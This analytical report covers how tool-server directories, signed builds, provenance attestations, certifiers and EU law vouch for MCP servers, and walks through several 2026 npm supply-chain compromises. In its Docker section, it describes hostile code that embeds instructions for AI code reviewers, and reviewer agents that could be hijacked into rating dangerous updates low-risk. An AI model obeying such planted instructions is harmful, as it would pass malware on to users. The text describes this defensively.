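GitHub started with a small, hand-picked list. Its registry had 44 servers when GitHub published its guide to using it, including servers from Notion, Stripe and Microsoft. The guide suggests judging a server by its stars and by whether it comes from a verified organisation. Verification is a much better signal, since attackers can fake stars. When GitHub opened its registry, it planned to show servers from the official registry automatically. That would make its list far more complete, but users could then infer little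 about GitHub's opinion of a server from its inclusion.

GitHub also lets a company's administrators set up an internal registry of approved servers, and the code editor VS Code won't install any others. Developers at that company don't need to interpret badges because the administrators have already decided which servers to allow, but the company has to find people who can make that decision.

Microsoft has several marks with similar names but very different evidence behind them. A blue badge shows that Microsoft has verified an app's publisher, and Microsoft's *Publisher verification* warns that the badge "doesn't imply or indicate quality criteria". The next tier, Publisher Attestation, is a questionnaire with more than 80 factors, covering security and data handling. Most developers can finish it in an hour or less. Microsoft checks that the developer's answers are complete and consistent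 but doesn't independently verify them. The attestation is one of the few marks with a clear expiry date. It lapses after a year, and Microsoft may revoke it sooner if the answers prove misleading.

The highest tier, Microsoft 365 Certification, involves a yearly independent audit and penetration test, in which testers try to break into the app. Microsoft bases the audit on standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. All these marks are for apps in general, so a company could hold one for its app without anyone examining its tool server.

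Microsoft has a separate certification for tool servers. According to its February 2026 description, the publisher must pass business verification and own or control the server's address. Software checks the submission, then staff test each tool. If a server's tools use AI or act on users' data, Microsoft also tests them with adversarial scenarios. Publishers must resubmit when they add tools or make significant changes, and Microsoft says it monitors certified servers continuously.

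As Microsoft describes it, its review of tool servers is the most thorough of the four companies', but the description doesn't establish how well its staff carry it out. The review also covers few servers. In July, Microsoft's *Dataverse Is Your Agent Data Platform* (2026) put the company's catalogue at more than 60 servers, including Microsoft's own, compared with many thousands in the official registry. For one type of listing, Microsoft also requires each customer's administrator to approve the server before Copilot can connect to it.

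| Mark | Check on the publisher | Who tests the tools | When a developer changes a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Community | Details from the developer; no proof of domain | Software, by default | The change goes live |
| Anthropic, Verified | The same | A person tests each tool | The change goes live |
| OpenAI, approved plugin | Legal identity and control of the domain | Software, people or both | The old definition stays until the new one passes |
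| Microsoft, certified server | Business identity and control of the domain | Software, then people | The publisher must resubmit if the change is significant |

### The gatekeeper objection

The companies that run these directories compete with some of the developers in them. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ask plugins to offer something that ChatGPT and Codex don't already do. OpenAI might therefore refuse a developer's better version of a built-in feature, and an approved plugin might later break the rule if OpenAI adds the same feature. The guidelines also ban selling subscriptions and other digital products through plugins. The usage data that helps a client's maker spot bad tools can also help it find successful ones to imitate.

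A developer whose server is refused can still reach users. Anthropic lets users add any remote server as a Custom connector if they have its address, and OpenAI offers custom connections for private use. Because MCP is a common standard, the developer can also offer the same server to other clients. Marketplaces do accept products from rivals. Microsoft, for example, distributes its plugin for the business data platform Dataverse through marketplaces for Claude and Cursor, a coding assistant that competes with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. But Claude never suggests Custom connectors in conversation, and they lack some features. As of April, they also required a paid plan. Few users are likely to look for a server's address when they can add something similar from the directory in one click.

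The rules also favour established services over outsiders. OpenAI won't approve plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service, and Microsoft rejects independent publishers unless they partner with the service's owner. These rules keep out impostors, but also a volunteer who writes a good server for a company that hasn't made one. The open registry is still the natural place to publish such a server.

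Developers also complain about unclear criteria. Anthropic publishes its common reasons for rejection, and in April it attributed 30% of rejections to missing annotations, which are easy to fix. But it also said that meeting its standards didn't guarantee a place. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a developer on OpenAI's forum learned that they had to enter their verified name exactly, then couldn't find where OpenAI displayed it. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, checks publishers' identities and reads plugins' code, but its *Cursor Marketplace Publisher Terms* state that the company gives no reasons for its decisions. Keeping some details of a security scan secret may be justified, since attackers would use them to avoid detection, but that doesn't justify withholding the reason for a rejection over a name or a missing privacy policy.

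Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to remove a listing at any time for any reason, and OpenAI says it may do so without notice. Staff need to act at once when they find malware, but a narrower power would be enough for that. For example, they could be allowed to hide a suspicious server immediately and then be required to give its developer an explanation by a set date. OpenAI allows appeals by email but hears them itself. Removal may not fully protect users, because anyone with the address of a server that Anthropic has delisted can add it again as a Custom connector unless Anthropic also blocks the traffic.

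Queues are a harder problem because careful review takes time. OpenAI gives no estimate for reviews and won't speed them up on request. In April, Anthropic said it couldn't promise to answer every submission. In *Pending Review*, a developer on Cursor's forum asked about a plugin submitted around 24 June and learned that the company had moved to a new publishing site and probably wouldn't process the old submission. Anthropic now lists most connectors after an automated scan, and OpenAI lets automated checks approve changes to tools. This has shortened the wait, but the resulting marks depend more on how good the scanners are.

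Labels also affect a developer's business. In April, Anthropic told potential partners that it had "no preferred-connector designation" and no faster route through review, and that it didn't favour any connector in its recommendations. By late June its directory had a Verified label, and by November that label affected how users discover a connector and which features it can offer. For example, only a Verified connector can embed websites in Claude's interface or use a different address for each customer. Users can also discover connectors when Claude suggests them in conversation.

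Anthropic could reply that Verified describes a level of review and every listed connector is eligible for suggestions. Anthropic takes no payment for placement, and Claude sometimes asks the user to choose between several music or restaurant services. Restricting embedded websites to connectors that a person has tested also seems sensible. But a checkmark that brings extra features and affects discovery is hard to tell apart from a preferred designation, especially when developers can't apply for it.

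Anthropic ranks connectors by usage and picks useful ones for Verified review, so a connector with many users is more likely to get the checkmark, which may then bring it more users. A newer connector that is just as safe could stay at Community for a long time. OpenAI keeps promotion more separate from approval. An approved plugin appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it; otherwise, users have to search for it by name or follow a link. Developers can't ask to be selected there either, but plugins that aren't selected have passed the same review as those that are.

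## Building from pinned source and signing the result

The companies that run assistants mostly review how a server behaves, but a server can behave well for a reviewer and badly for someone else. Some engineers propose certifying only that a trusted builder made this exact file from one fixed copy of the source code and signed it.

### The case for certifying the build

The scheme relies on a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Nobody has a practical way to change even one character of the file without changing the fingerprint. If a builder publishes the fingerprint of version 1.2.0 of a weather server, users can calculate the fingerprint of their own copy and check whether the two match.

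Everyone who computes a file's fingerprint gets the same result, but the claim "this server is safe" can't be checked in the same way. Two competent reviewers may disagree about it, and their answers depend on what they tested.

Signing also takes little work. Schipper reports that indexed servers put out an average of 3,657 releases a day in the month to 6 September 2026. Machines could easily fingerprint and sign that much code, though people couldn't read it all. A signer also has less room to favour its own product, because it doesn't have to judge anyone's.

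Perhaps the best argument for fingerprints is that they let everyone tell which code a reviewer approved, even years later. If a reviewer approves only "the weather server", users may apply that approval to whatever the developer publishes next under the same name.

Building from public source also keeps out code hidden outside that source. A builder using only the visible source of the fake Oura Ring server would probably have left out the extra file that contained the malware.

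Malicious code has a fingerprint too, of course, so somebody still has to read the source.

### Docker's catalogue

Docker makes software that runs programs in containers, which limit what a program can reach on the user's machine. It distributes each program as an image, a package with everything it needs to run. In December 2025, Docker (2025) described how it had applied pinning, review and signing to its catalogue of tool servers.

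Each local server's entry now names one commit, a saved state of the source code that the version-control system Git identifies by a fingerprint. The entry for Amazon's AWS CDK server, for example, gives the address of a public repository, a commit beginning `7bace1f8` and the folder to build. Without the commit, Docker would build whatever was in the repository that day. A version tag such as "v1.2.0" wouldn't prevent this, because a developer can move the tag to different code. Docker's system rejects an entry if the commit fingerprint is missing or malformed.

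Docker then builds the image, writes the commit into its metadata and signs it. A user with the right tools can check the signature against Docker's public key and read the commit. This shows that Docker made the image and says it came from that commit. A user who doesn't trust Docker would have to build the same commit and compare the two images. This only works if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical image.

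A pinned server would soon become outdated if nobody moved the pin, so a program checks each server's repository every night for newer commits. When it finds one, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that people can inspect before accepting. Each server gets its own pull request, so there is a record of what new code entered the catalogue and who approved it.

Two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, review the new code, write a report and add labels such as `security-risk:high` or `security-blocked`. In Docker's example, the review covered 23 commits to a toolkit from the payments company Stripe and rated the overall risk medium. A critical finding blocks the update. High and medium findings only produce warnings, and anything lower passes.

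Hostile code may contain comments with instructions meant for an AI agent reading it, so Docker treats its own AI reviewers as untrusted. Each one runs in a container with a temporary, read-only copy of the code and no direct internet access. A separate program adds the keys for the AI service to the agent's requests, so the agent never holds them. Docker keeps only two files from the agent's output, the report and the list of labels. An attacker who took control of the agent couldn't use it to steal Docker's secrets or change the code, but might still get it to label a dangerous update as low-risk.

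At the time, Docker's staff read the reports themselves. The agents had found logic errors with security implications but nothing malicious. Docker planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the criteria. The catalogue's safety would then depend heavily on the agents' accuracy.

Docker also gave each server an icon showing whether it comes from a "known publisher" or from the community. Docker reviews the code in both cases, so the icon shows who maintains the server, not the result of the review.

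In mid-2025, "community" servers in this catalogue were those whose developers had packaged the images themselves, outside Docker's control, while the others were labelled "Built by Docker". According to its current documentation, Docker now builds and signs every local server in the catalogue. This is an improvement because users no longer have to work out which local servers Docker built and signed. The catalogue is still in beta, though, and has just over 300 servers. Docker also lets companies make their own smaller catalogues, with private servers and only the public ones they have approved.

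### What a provenance mark on a package page means

npm and PyPI leave the building to developers. A package's page could always link to a source repository, but the developer typed in that link, and the package might contain different code. To close this gap, GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) announced a verifiable record of the source and build steps behind each package. GitHub, which owns npm, compared the record to an art historian's chronology of who has owned a painting.

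The record depends on the developer using an automated build service, such as GitHub Actions. The developer writes a workflow, a file of steps for the service to follow. When the workflow runs, the service gives that run a short-lived identity token containing the names of the repository and workflow.

Sigstore, a free set of signing tools, uses this token to create a signature. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token, issues a certificate containing the build information, and records the certificate in a public log where tampering would be evident. Developers don't have to guard a signing key for years, because the certificate soon expires.

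The same token can replace the developer's password for publishing. In this arrangement, called trusted publishing, the developer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package, and the registry accepts releases from there. The workflow doesn't need a long-lived publishing password that an attacker could steal. npm automatically adds provenance to packages published this way. PyPI also offers trusted publishing and attestations.

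A provenance mark on an npm page shows which service built that version of the package, from which commit in which public repository, and with which instructions. npm adds a second attestation, which records that an authorised user published the package. npm warns in its documentation that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code", but it does give developers a link to the source, which they can inspect.

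npm also repeats part of the check later. When someone views a package's provenance, npm looks for the linked commit and repository, and shows an error if either has gone, as GitHub (2023) explained when the feature left its trial period. Few other badges on tool servers get checked again each time somebody looks at them.

How far users can trust the record depends on the build service. The project behind Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a standard that grades this, places npm's built-in provenance at Build Level 2 (SLSA, 2026). Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot influence another or reach the key that signs the record. At Level 3, users therefore trust the service to keep the build free of interference, instead of trusting each developer as they do at Level 2.

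In 2026, attackers compromised both build processes and source code, and the malicious packages still had valid provenance. Some early guidance had promised more from provenance. *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023), from a working group for package registry operators at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, said users could verify a package's contents "instead of having to trust that the build process or source code wasn't compromised".

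### One valid attestation, link by link

One of those packages was a tool server, `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`. On 9 September 2026, someone used a maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of it on npm. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the findings of the security firm CloudSEK, which traced the attack almost minute by minute.

The attacker could already change the project's main branch, and CloudSEK suspects that malware on a developer's machine had stolen this access. The attacker edited three lines so that any change to the main branch would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so it could publish unattended. Version 0.2.20 wouldn't install. Version 0.2.21 worked and stayed the latest version for about 35 minutes. One malicious line in a 99-kilobyte file gave the attacker remote control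 of the user's machine when the user started the server.

A careful user who checked version 0.2.21 could have drawn these conclusions:

| Link | What the valid attestation established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Repository to commit | The build started from a particular commit in the real repository | Who was using the maintainer's account |
| Commit to build | GitHub Actions ran the project's workflow on that commit | Whether the maintainer wanted that workflow |
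| Build to package | The package carried the identity of that run | Whether anything had interfered with the run |
| Package to registry | npm accepted the release from an authorised workflow | Whether any honest person had approved it |
| Registry to user | The user's copy matched the one on npm | What the server would do when it started |

Everything in the middle column was true, and the release would have passed `npm audit signatures`, the command that checks attestations on a user's machine. CloudSEK wrote, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

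The attestation still had some value because it linked the malware to the attacker's commit in Sigstore's public log, where anyone can still see the record. A user who followed the link before installing could also have found the malicious line, though few people would read a file that large before trying a tool server.

### TanStack: honest source, malicious package

Reading the source wouldn't have helped detect the attack in the best-documented case of 2026. On 11 May, an attacker published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a group of popular open-source libraries for building web applications. The attacker used TanStack's real release workflow, without changing it or stealing an npm password.

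InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises TanStack's own investigation. The day before the compromise, the attacker copied the TanStack Router repository under another name and opened a pull request that looked harmless. One of TanStack's workflows automatically ran code from pull requests with the project's own privileges, a known mistake in setting up GitHub Actions.

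The attacker's code used those privileges to plant altered files in a cache of downloaded packages that GitHub Actions keeps to save time. TanStack's release workflow used the same cache. When the maintainers later accepted some unrelated changes, the release workflow started and loaded the altered files. Malicious code in those files ran during the tests, read the run's identity token from the machine's memory, and used it to publish straight to npm. According to the security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the technique for reading the token came unchanged from an attack in March 2025.

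In about six minutes, the attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages. Anyone who installed one could lose cloud passwords, GitHub tokens and the keys they used to log in to other machines. The malware also published infected versions of other npm packages the victim maintained, spreading to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. One victim, the software company Grafana Labs, faced a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intrusion had reached only its GitHub environment, not customers' production systems.

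The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations that named the right repository, workflow and branch, but the attestations pointed to legitimate code that didn't match the packages. In the dforge case, the attestation pointed to a malicious commit.

Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, partly because the attacker made a mistake. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so both runs that published packages failed. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could otherwise have gone undetected for much longer. SLSA points out that an alert for any package published from a failed run would have caught it within minutes, but standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether the run succeeded.

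Several reports described the malicious packages as having Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project disputes this, because the build service let one run poison another's cache and let the build access its signing identity, and Level 3 forbids both. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument seems right. A service that met Level 3 would have prevented this attack. It wouldn't have stopped the dforge attacker, who changed the source and then let the build run normally.

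### Was TanStack an exception?

Malicious releases got through genuine pipelines several more times that summer. In June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to push commits that bypassed code review. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 compromised packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. In July, someone stole a privileged token from an automated account at AsyncAPI, a project for describing software interfaces. Microsoft (2026) found that the release workflows then gave valid provenance to packages built from unauthorised commits.

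On 28 July, Ose and Steindler's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026) described the changes GitHub made in response. But a month later, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool, all with valid provenance. The dforge attack followed in September.

Trusted publishing also had a flaw, which the firm Bloom Security found. npm identified an authorised repository by its name rather than its permanent number. Anyone who claimed an abandoned repository name could therefore publish to the package that still trusted it, Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. More than 1,500 packages were vulnerable, with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after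 Bloom's report, according to Adebayo (2026) in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. The provenance of an attacker's release would presumably have named the repository a user expected. The official MCP registry's names have the same weakness.

Provenance is still useful despite these cases, because an attacker who steals only a publishing password can't produce the usual attestation. This seems to have happened to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. An attacker took over its npm prefix and published 143 packages with a malicious dependency, without touching Mastra's source. SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* notes that Mastra's real releases carry provenance and the malicious ones did not. The missing attestation was stronger evidence of a problem than a valid one would have been of safety, and a client that refused any update without its usual attestation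 would have blocked the malicious packages.

### Stronger versions of the method

SLSA describes several ways to strengthen the chain, including a second kind of record, about the source, showing whether the repository required review of each change and who took part. A client that also demanded this record would probably have rejected the dforge release, if the project had required a second person's approval and the attacker couldn't switch that rule off. But many tool servers have only one developer, so there may be nobody else to approve changes.

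Another is independent rebuilding, in which a rebuilder builds the same source on separate machines and publishes the result in its own repository. Poisoned files in the developer's cache don't reach the rebuilder's machines. If the build is reproducible, the rebuilder can also compare its file with the developer's, and an attack like the one on TanStack would show up as a difference.

Docker is already a rebuilder in this sense, since it makes each local server's image itself. If an attacker poisoned the release workflow of a server in its catalogue, Docker's image of that server wouldn't inherit the problem from the workflow. (It could still pick up a bad dependency during the build, because the commit fixes the server's own source but not necessarily everything the build downloads.)

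Docker's method would help in a different way against an attack like dforge's, in which the malicious version was the latest for barely half an hour. Docker's nightly program might never have proposed that version, and if it had, the agents and staff would have had a chance to find the malicious line before users received it. They would face the same task if the developer were the attacker, as with `postmark-mcp`, but the signature would then add only a reliable record of whose code it was.

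Rebuilding also makes all users depend on Docker's build system instead of on hundreds of developers' systems. An attacker who compromised Docker's system or its signing key could put a valid signature on any server in the catalogue, so a single failure would affect many more people. Rebuilding is probably still a good trade for most users, because Docker can afford better protection than a volunteer can.

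### How many servers have a signed build

Few servers have a build attestation. Only about 7% of the servers in Schipper's September index were on npm or PyPI, and 2,122 of these had one. That is about 41% of the packaged servers, a respectable share for an optional measure, but less than 3% of the whole index. Since npm creates attestations automatically under trusted publishing, some of the developers behind these servers may not have thought about provenance.

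Including Docker's catalogue would raise the share by less than half a percentage point, even if none of its 300 or so servers were among the 2,122.

Users copy the other 68,958 servers from repositories, where every Git commit has a fingerprint. A user can record which commit they installed, and a reviewer can name the one they read, so Schipper is slightly too pessimistic in writing that these servers have nothing cryptographic to check. But nobody has signed a build, and a user who copies the newest code gets whatever is there that day. npm accepts provenance only from public repositories, so developers who keep their source private can't provide it there either.

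The method hardly applies to remote servers, because the user has no file to fingerprint. A provider could publish a signed build of version 1.2.0 and run different code. Docker lists remote services from companies such as Notion and Linear in the same catalogue as local servers, and describes the catalogue as a "curated collection of verified MCP servers". For a local server, the basis for that description is an image that Docker built and signed, but Docker's signature can't cover the code that a remote server runs.

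Providers could narrow this gap with processors that sign a fingerprint of the program they have loaded. The client would need to check that signature each time it connected and compare the fingerprint with that of a reviewed build. Without something like this, a badge for a remote server has to be based on who runs it and how it has behaved so far.

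## Independent certifiers and public authorities

A certifier with no stake in the server or the assistant could investigate who runs a remote server and how it has behaved, and could read the source code of local servers. A few small businesses already sell checks on tool servers. Public authorities have so far produced an American standards programme and a European law that covers some tool servers.

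### The case for an outsider

OpenAI may refuse a plugin that repeats something ChatGPT already does, and Docker reviews servers for a catalogue it wants people to use. Developers and users have less reason to suspect an outside certifier's decisions, because it has no rival product to protect or catalogue to fill.

An independent certifier could also apply one standard across all clients. A developer who wants to reach users of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot currently faces three reviews with different rules, and "verified" doesn't mean the same thing in each directory. If the companies accepted a common certificate, the developer would prepare one test account and one set of documents. Smaller clients that can't afford reviewers could rely on the same certificate.

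The law can also hold a certifier accountable for its marks. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of hardware and software, sets rules for the outside assessors it calls notified bodies. An assessor can't design, sell or maintain the products it assesses, or offer consultancy that conflicts with its independence. The pay of its managers and assessment staff can't depend on the number of assessments they do or on the results. It must have liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

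An assessor must also report every refused or withdrawn certificate to its supervising authority and share negative results with other assessors of similar products, so a company that fails with one assessor can't hide that from the next one. By contrast, Anthropic's directory terms don't require Anthropic to monitor what it lists.

### Scores and certificates on sale

CraftedTrust, a scoring site for tool servers, offers publishers a free scan and a public score but charges for a badge, according to its *For Publishers*. "Standard" certification costs $399 a year per server and includes a review, a badge and monthly automated rescans. "Premium" costs $999 a year per server and adds a deeper review, weekly monitoring and a further check each quarter.

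CraftedTrust says paying for a review doesn't raise a server's score, and its listings are at least consistent with this. In April 2026, its page in a server directory, *CraftedTrust*, showed an uncertified server with a score of 92 and a "Premium Certified" one with 78. But the certified server was CraftedTrust's own, so the company had apparently certified its own product.

The same page listed 6,975 indexed servers and two live attestations. If "attestations" means certificates, there are too few to judge whether certified servers are better than others. CraftedTrust's founder runs the business and also leads work on its scoring method, so the person who sets the standard also gains from sales. CraftedTrust sells guided reviews for $149, in which an analyst can help a publisher with a complicated set-up. The European rules don't apply to CraftedTrust, but an assessor under those rules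 might have to give up either the reviews or the help with set-up.

Another business, *ServerCard Trust MCP*, sells a narrower check of the metadata that a server publishes about itself.

A free service avoids the conflict over fees but may struggle to keep going. Glama's *MCP Trust Registry* describes a project that grades servers from A to F and says its grades "are not endorsements, certifications, or claims that a server is malicious". The project lists 31 servers and withholds the grades of eight. The operator switched off the weekly rescans on 11 July 2026. Under the project's policy, a scan goes stale after 90 days, so every grade from before that date is now stale unless the operator has rescanned the server by hand.

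### Bodies that could issue a mark

Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The foundation could write a test for tool servers and let independent laboratories run it. The registry's working group couldn't do this by itself, because Model Context Protocol requires the core maintainers to approve any expansion of its scope, and the group's April list of planned work didn't include a certification scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the foundation's founders, so the foundation would have to show that the two companies couldn't influence the results.

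OWASP, a security non-profit, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, publish security guidance that certifiers can use. CraftedTrust's home page describes its service as "aligned to" both, and CraftedTrust says it uses their guidance to help translate its findings. This doesn't mean that either body has examined the servers or approved CraftedTrust.

OpenSSF already offers a free mark, the Best Practices badge. A project's developers earn it mainly by answering questions about how they run the project. On bestpractices.dev, for example, the MCP server iris-eval's developers answered a question about rules for contributors by linking to their own rules. Anyone can follow the link and check, but the developers are largely certifying themselves. The badge is better evidence that a project is orderly than that its server is safe.

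### Which servers the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act puts most of its duties on manufacturers. They must assess a product's security risks, handle its vulnerabilities for a support period (normally at least five years), and declare that it meets the law's requirements. They then add the CE mark, which for software goes on the declaration or the product's website.

The European Union lets the makers of most software do their own assessment for the CE mark, though many buyers probably assume the mark means an outsider has tested the product. It reserves outside assessment for products on its "important" and "critical" lists, and some of those can avoid it. Makers of "important" open-source products, for instance, may assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation. A weather server would almost certainly be on neither list, so its CE mark would be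 the developer's own claim. It would still carry more weight than an ordinary claim, because authorities can demand the documents behind it and order the product off the market.

The law reaches only some tool servers. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance from July, software must reach the user's side to count as a product, for example as a download. Software that runs remotely usually falls outside. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it suggests roughly these results:

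| Tool server | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Local server that a company sells | Full duties and a CE mark, usually after self-assessment |
| Free open-source local server that helps a company sell another service | Probably the same |
| Free open-source server from an individual who earns nothing from it | No duties |
| Free open-source server that a foundation supports for commercial use | Lighter duties for the foundation, which can't add a CE mark |
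| Remote server on its own | Usually outside |
| Remote server that the same company's installed product needs in order to work | Covered as part of that product |

The last row won't help with most remote servers. An assistant's desktop app may connect to hundreds of them, but they aren't part of the app because other companies built them. Larger cloud companies have security duties under a separate directive, NIS2. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the guidance doesn't resolve the overlap between the two laws.

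Hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself make anyone a distributor under the Act. The official MCP registry stores only records, so it probably has no duties. A commercial marketplace that supplies local servers might count as a distributor, and would then have to check that each product has its CE mark.

No tool server needs a CE mark under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act yet, because most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the EU platform for these reports has opened, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*. Member states are supposed to try to have enough outside assessors by 11 December 2026.

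The Act is likely to work better against careless companies than against criminals. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed a false declaration, and the authorities could have acted only after someone noticed that emails were being stolen.

### Voluntary attestation for open source

Article 25 of the Act may matter more for the many free servers that the main duties don't cover. It lets the European Commission set up voluntary programmes to assess open-source software against some or all of the Act's security requirements. Developers, users, public bodies and companies that build the software into their products could all request or pay for an assessment. For example, a bank could pay to have a volunteer's server assessed, so the assessor wouldn't depend on the volunteer for its fee.

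These programmes are still at an early stage. The page for *Implementing the Cyber Resilience Act*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, links to a survey on how they could work. In early 2026, FOSDEM slides on implementing the Act listed a study of the programmes.

Open-source groups disagree about attestation. Giacomoni (2026), in *ORC's Joint Statement*, presents it as a way to make manufacturers' checks easier and bring projects long-term funding. Neag, a policy adviser at OpenSSF, argues in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* against having developers, or the foundations that support them, sign attestations. Neag points out that foundations rarely control the code they would be vouching for, and that an attestation will probably be out of date by the time a manufacturer uses the software. If projects have to pay for attestations, those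 with money will look "certified" and the rest "unreliable", whatever the quality of their code.

Neag would rather have machine-readable records, such as signed build information and notices of known vulnerabilities, which manufacturers could check for themselves. These records suit a company with a security team, but a person choosing a calendar server at home would still need somebody to interpret them.

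Most of Neag's objections are to statements from the developers' side. If a bank hired an outside laboratory, volunteers wouldn't have to take on liability or pay, but the laboratory's report would go out of date just as fast.

### What NIST has started

The United States has no comparable law in force for tool servers, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on AI agents. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST set a 9 March deadline for comments on agent security and a 2 April deadline for comments on how agents prove their identity and permissions.

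The announcement promises guidelines but no certificate. They could apply to both local and remote tool servers, since both must control which agents can call them. But the guidelines would affect a server only if its developer, a client or a customer adopted them. NIST could be most useful to certifiers, because CraftedTrust and its competitors currently each set their own requirements for servers to pass.

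### Why weak publishers want a seal most

An independent certifier's income usually comes from the publishers it judges. The certifier may lose a customer by refusing a certificate, and almost certainly will by withdrawing one. CraftedTrust, for example, would probably lose $399 a year if it withdrew a Standard certificate, but if it left a bad one in place, it would lose nothing until somebody found out.

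A badge is also most valuable to publishers whom users have little other reason to trust. An unknown developer gains more from one than a well-known payments company that can rely on its name, and a dishonest developer may gain the most. An earlier version of *CraftedTrust* invited publishers to "stand out in MCP marketplaces with a verified trust badge". If bad publishers are keener to apply than good ones, the certifier faces what economists call adverse selection.

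Suppose there are 1,000 servers, and 100 of them are bad. Ten per cent of the developers with sound servers apply for a seal, which makes 90 applications. Forty per cent of those with bad servers apply, which makes 40. The certifier passes all the sound servers and catches half of the bad ones:

| | Sound servers | Bad servers | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the seal | 90 | 20 | 18% |
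| Without the seal | 810 | 80 | 9% |

The certifier did some good by rejecting 20 bad servers, but a server with the seal is still twice as likely to be bad as one without it.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the general condition from Bayes' rule. A seal should raise a user's trust only if

P(seal | sound) > P(seal | bad),

meaning that sound servers get the seal more often than bad ones do. In the example, 10% of sound servers get it and 20% of bad ones. Developers of bad servers apply four times as often, so the certifier would have to catch more than three-quarters of those applications for the seal to be a good sign.

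### TRUSTe's seals

Edelman tested this on TRUSTe, the best-known seller of privacy seals for websites. The study covered about half a million popular sites and used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman then compared sites with and without a seal from TRUSTe or from a competitor, BBBOnLine:

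| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. They still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and after adjustments for traffic and type of site. These results are evidence against the explanation that certified sites did worse because they were more complex and had more ways to fail the tests.

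BBBOnLine checked applicants in more detail, and its sites look better. With only three failures, though, the difference could be due to chance.

The study has a weakness that matters for tool servers too. SiteAdvisor wasn't testing TRUSTe's rules, which didn't limit how much email a site sent or restrict the software it offered. Some of the 50 sites may have followed every rule and still been sites that users would want to avoid. This doesn't do much for the seal's value to users, who probably took it as a general sign of good conduct. (Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and the paper discloses this.)

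TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are consistent with Edelman's conclusion. In the example above, the certifier turned away 20 of 130 applicants, or 15%, but sites with its seal were still less likely to be trustworthy than sites without it.

TRUSTe's membership also seems to have become less trustworthy over time. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among its 28 members in January 1998, but judged 1.8% of members untrustworthy in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures cover the whole membership list and assume that a site's later behaviour is a fair guide to its earlier behaviour. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less respectable members then benefited from. A new badge for tool servers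 could easily decline in the same way if its first holders are famous companies.

TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 on and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

### What an issuer answers for

Issuers usually promise much less than their badges suggest. TRUSTe issued trust seals, but its terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications. CraftedTrust's *Developer Reference* calls its scores "decision support, not guarantees". The platforms have similar disclaimers.

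A disclaimer doesn't protect an issuer that misdescribes its own work. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe over two alleged deceptions. TRUSTe had told the public that it recertified every member each year, but the FTC counted more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013 in which it hadn't. TRUSTe had become a for-profit company in 2008, yet it kept recertifying sites whose privacy policies called it a non-profit, using wording that TRUSTe had originally given them.

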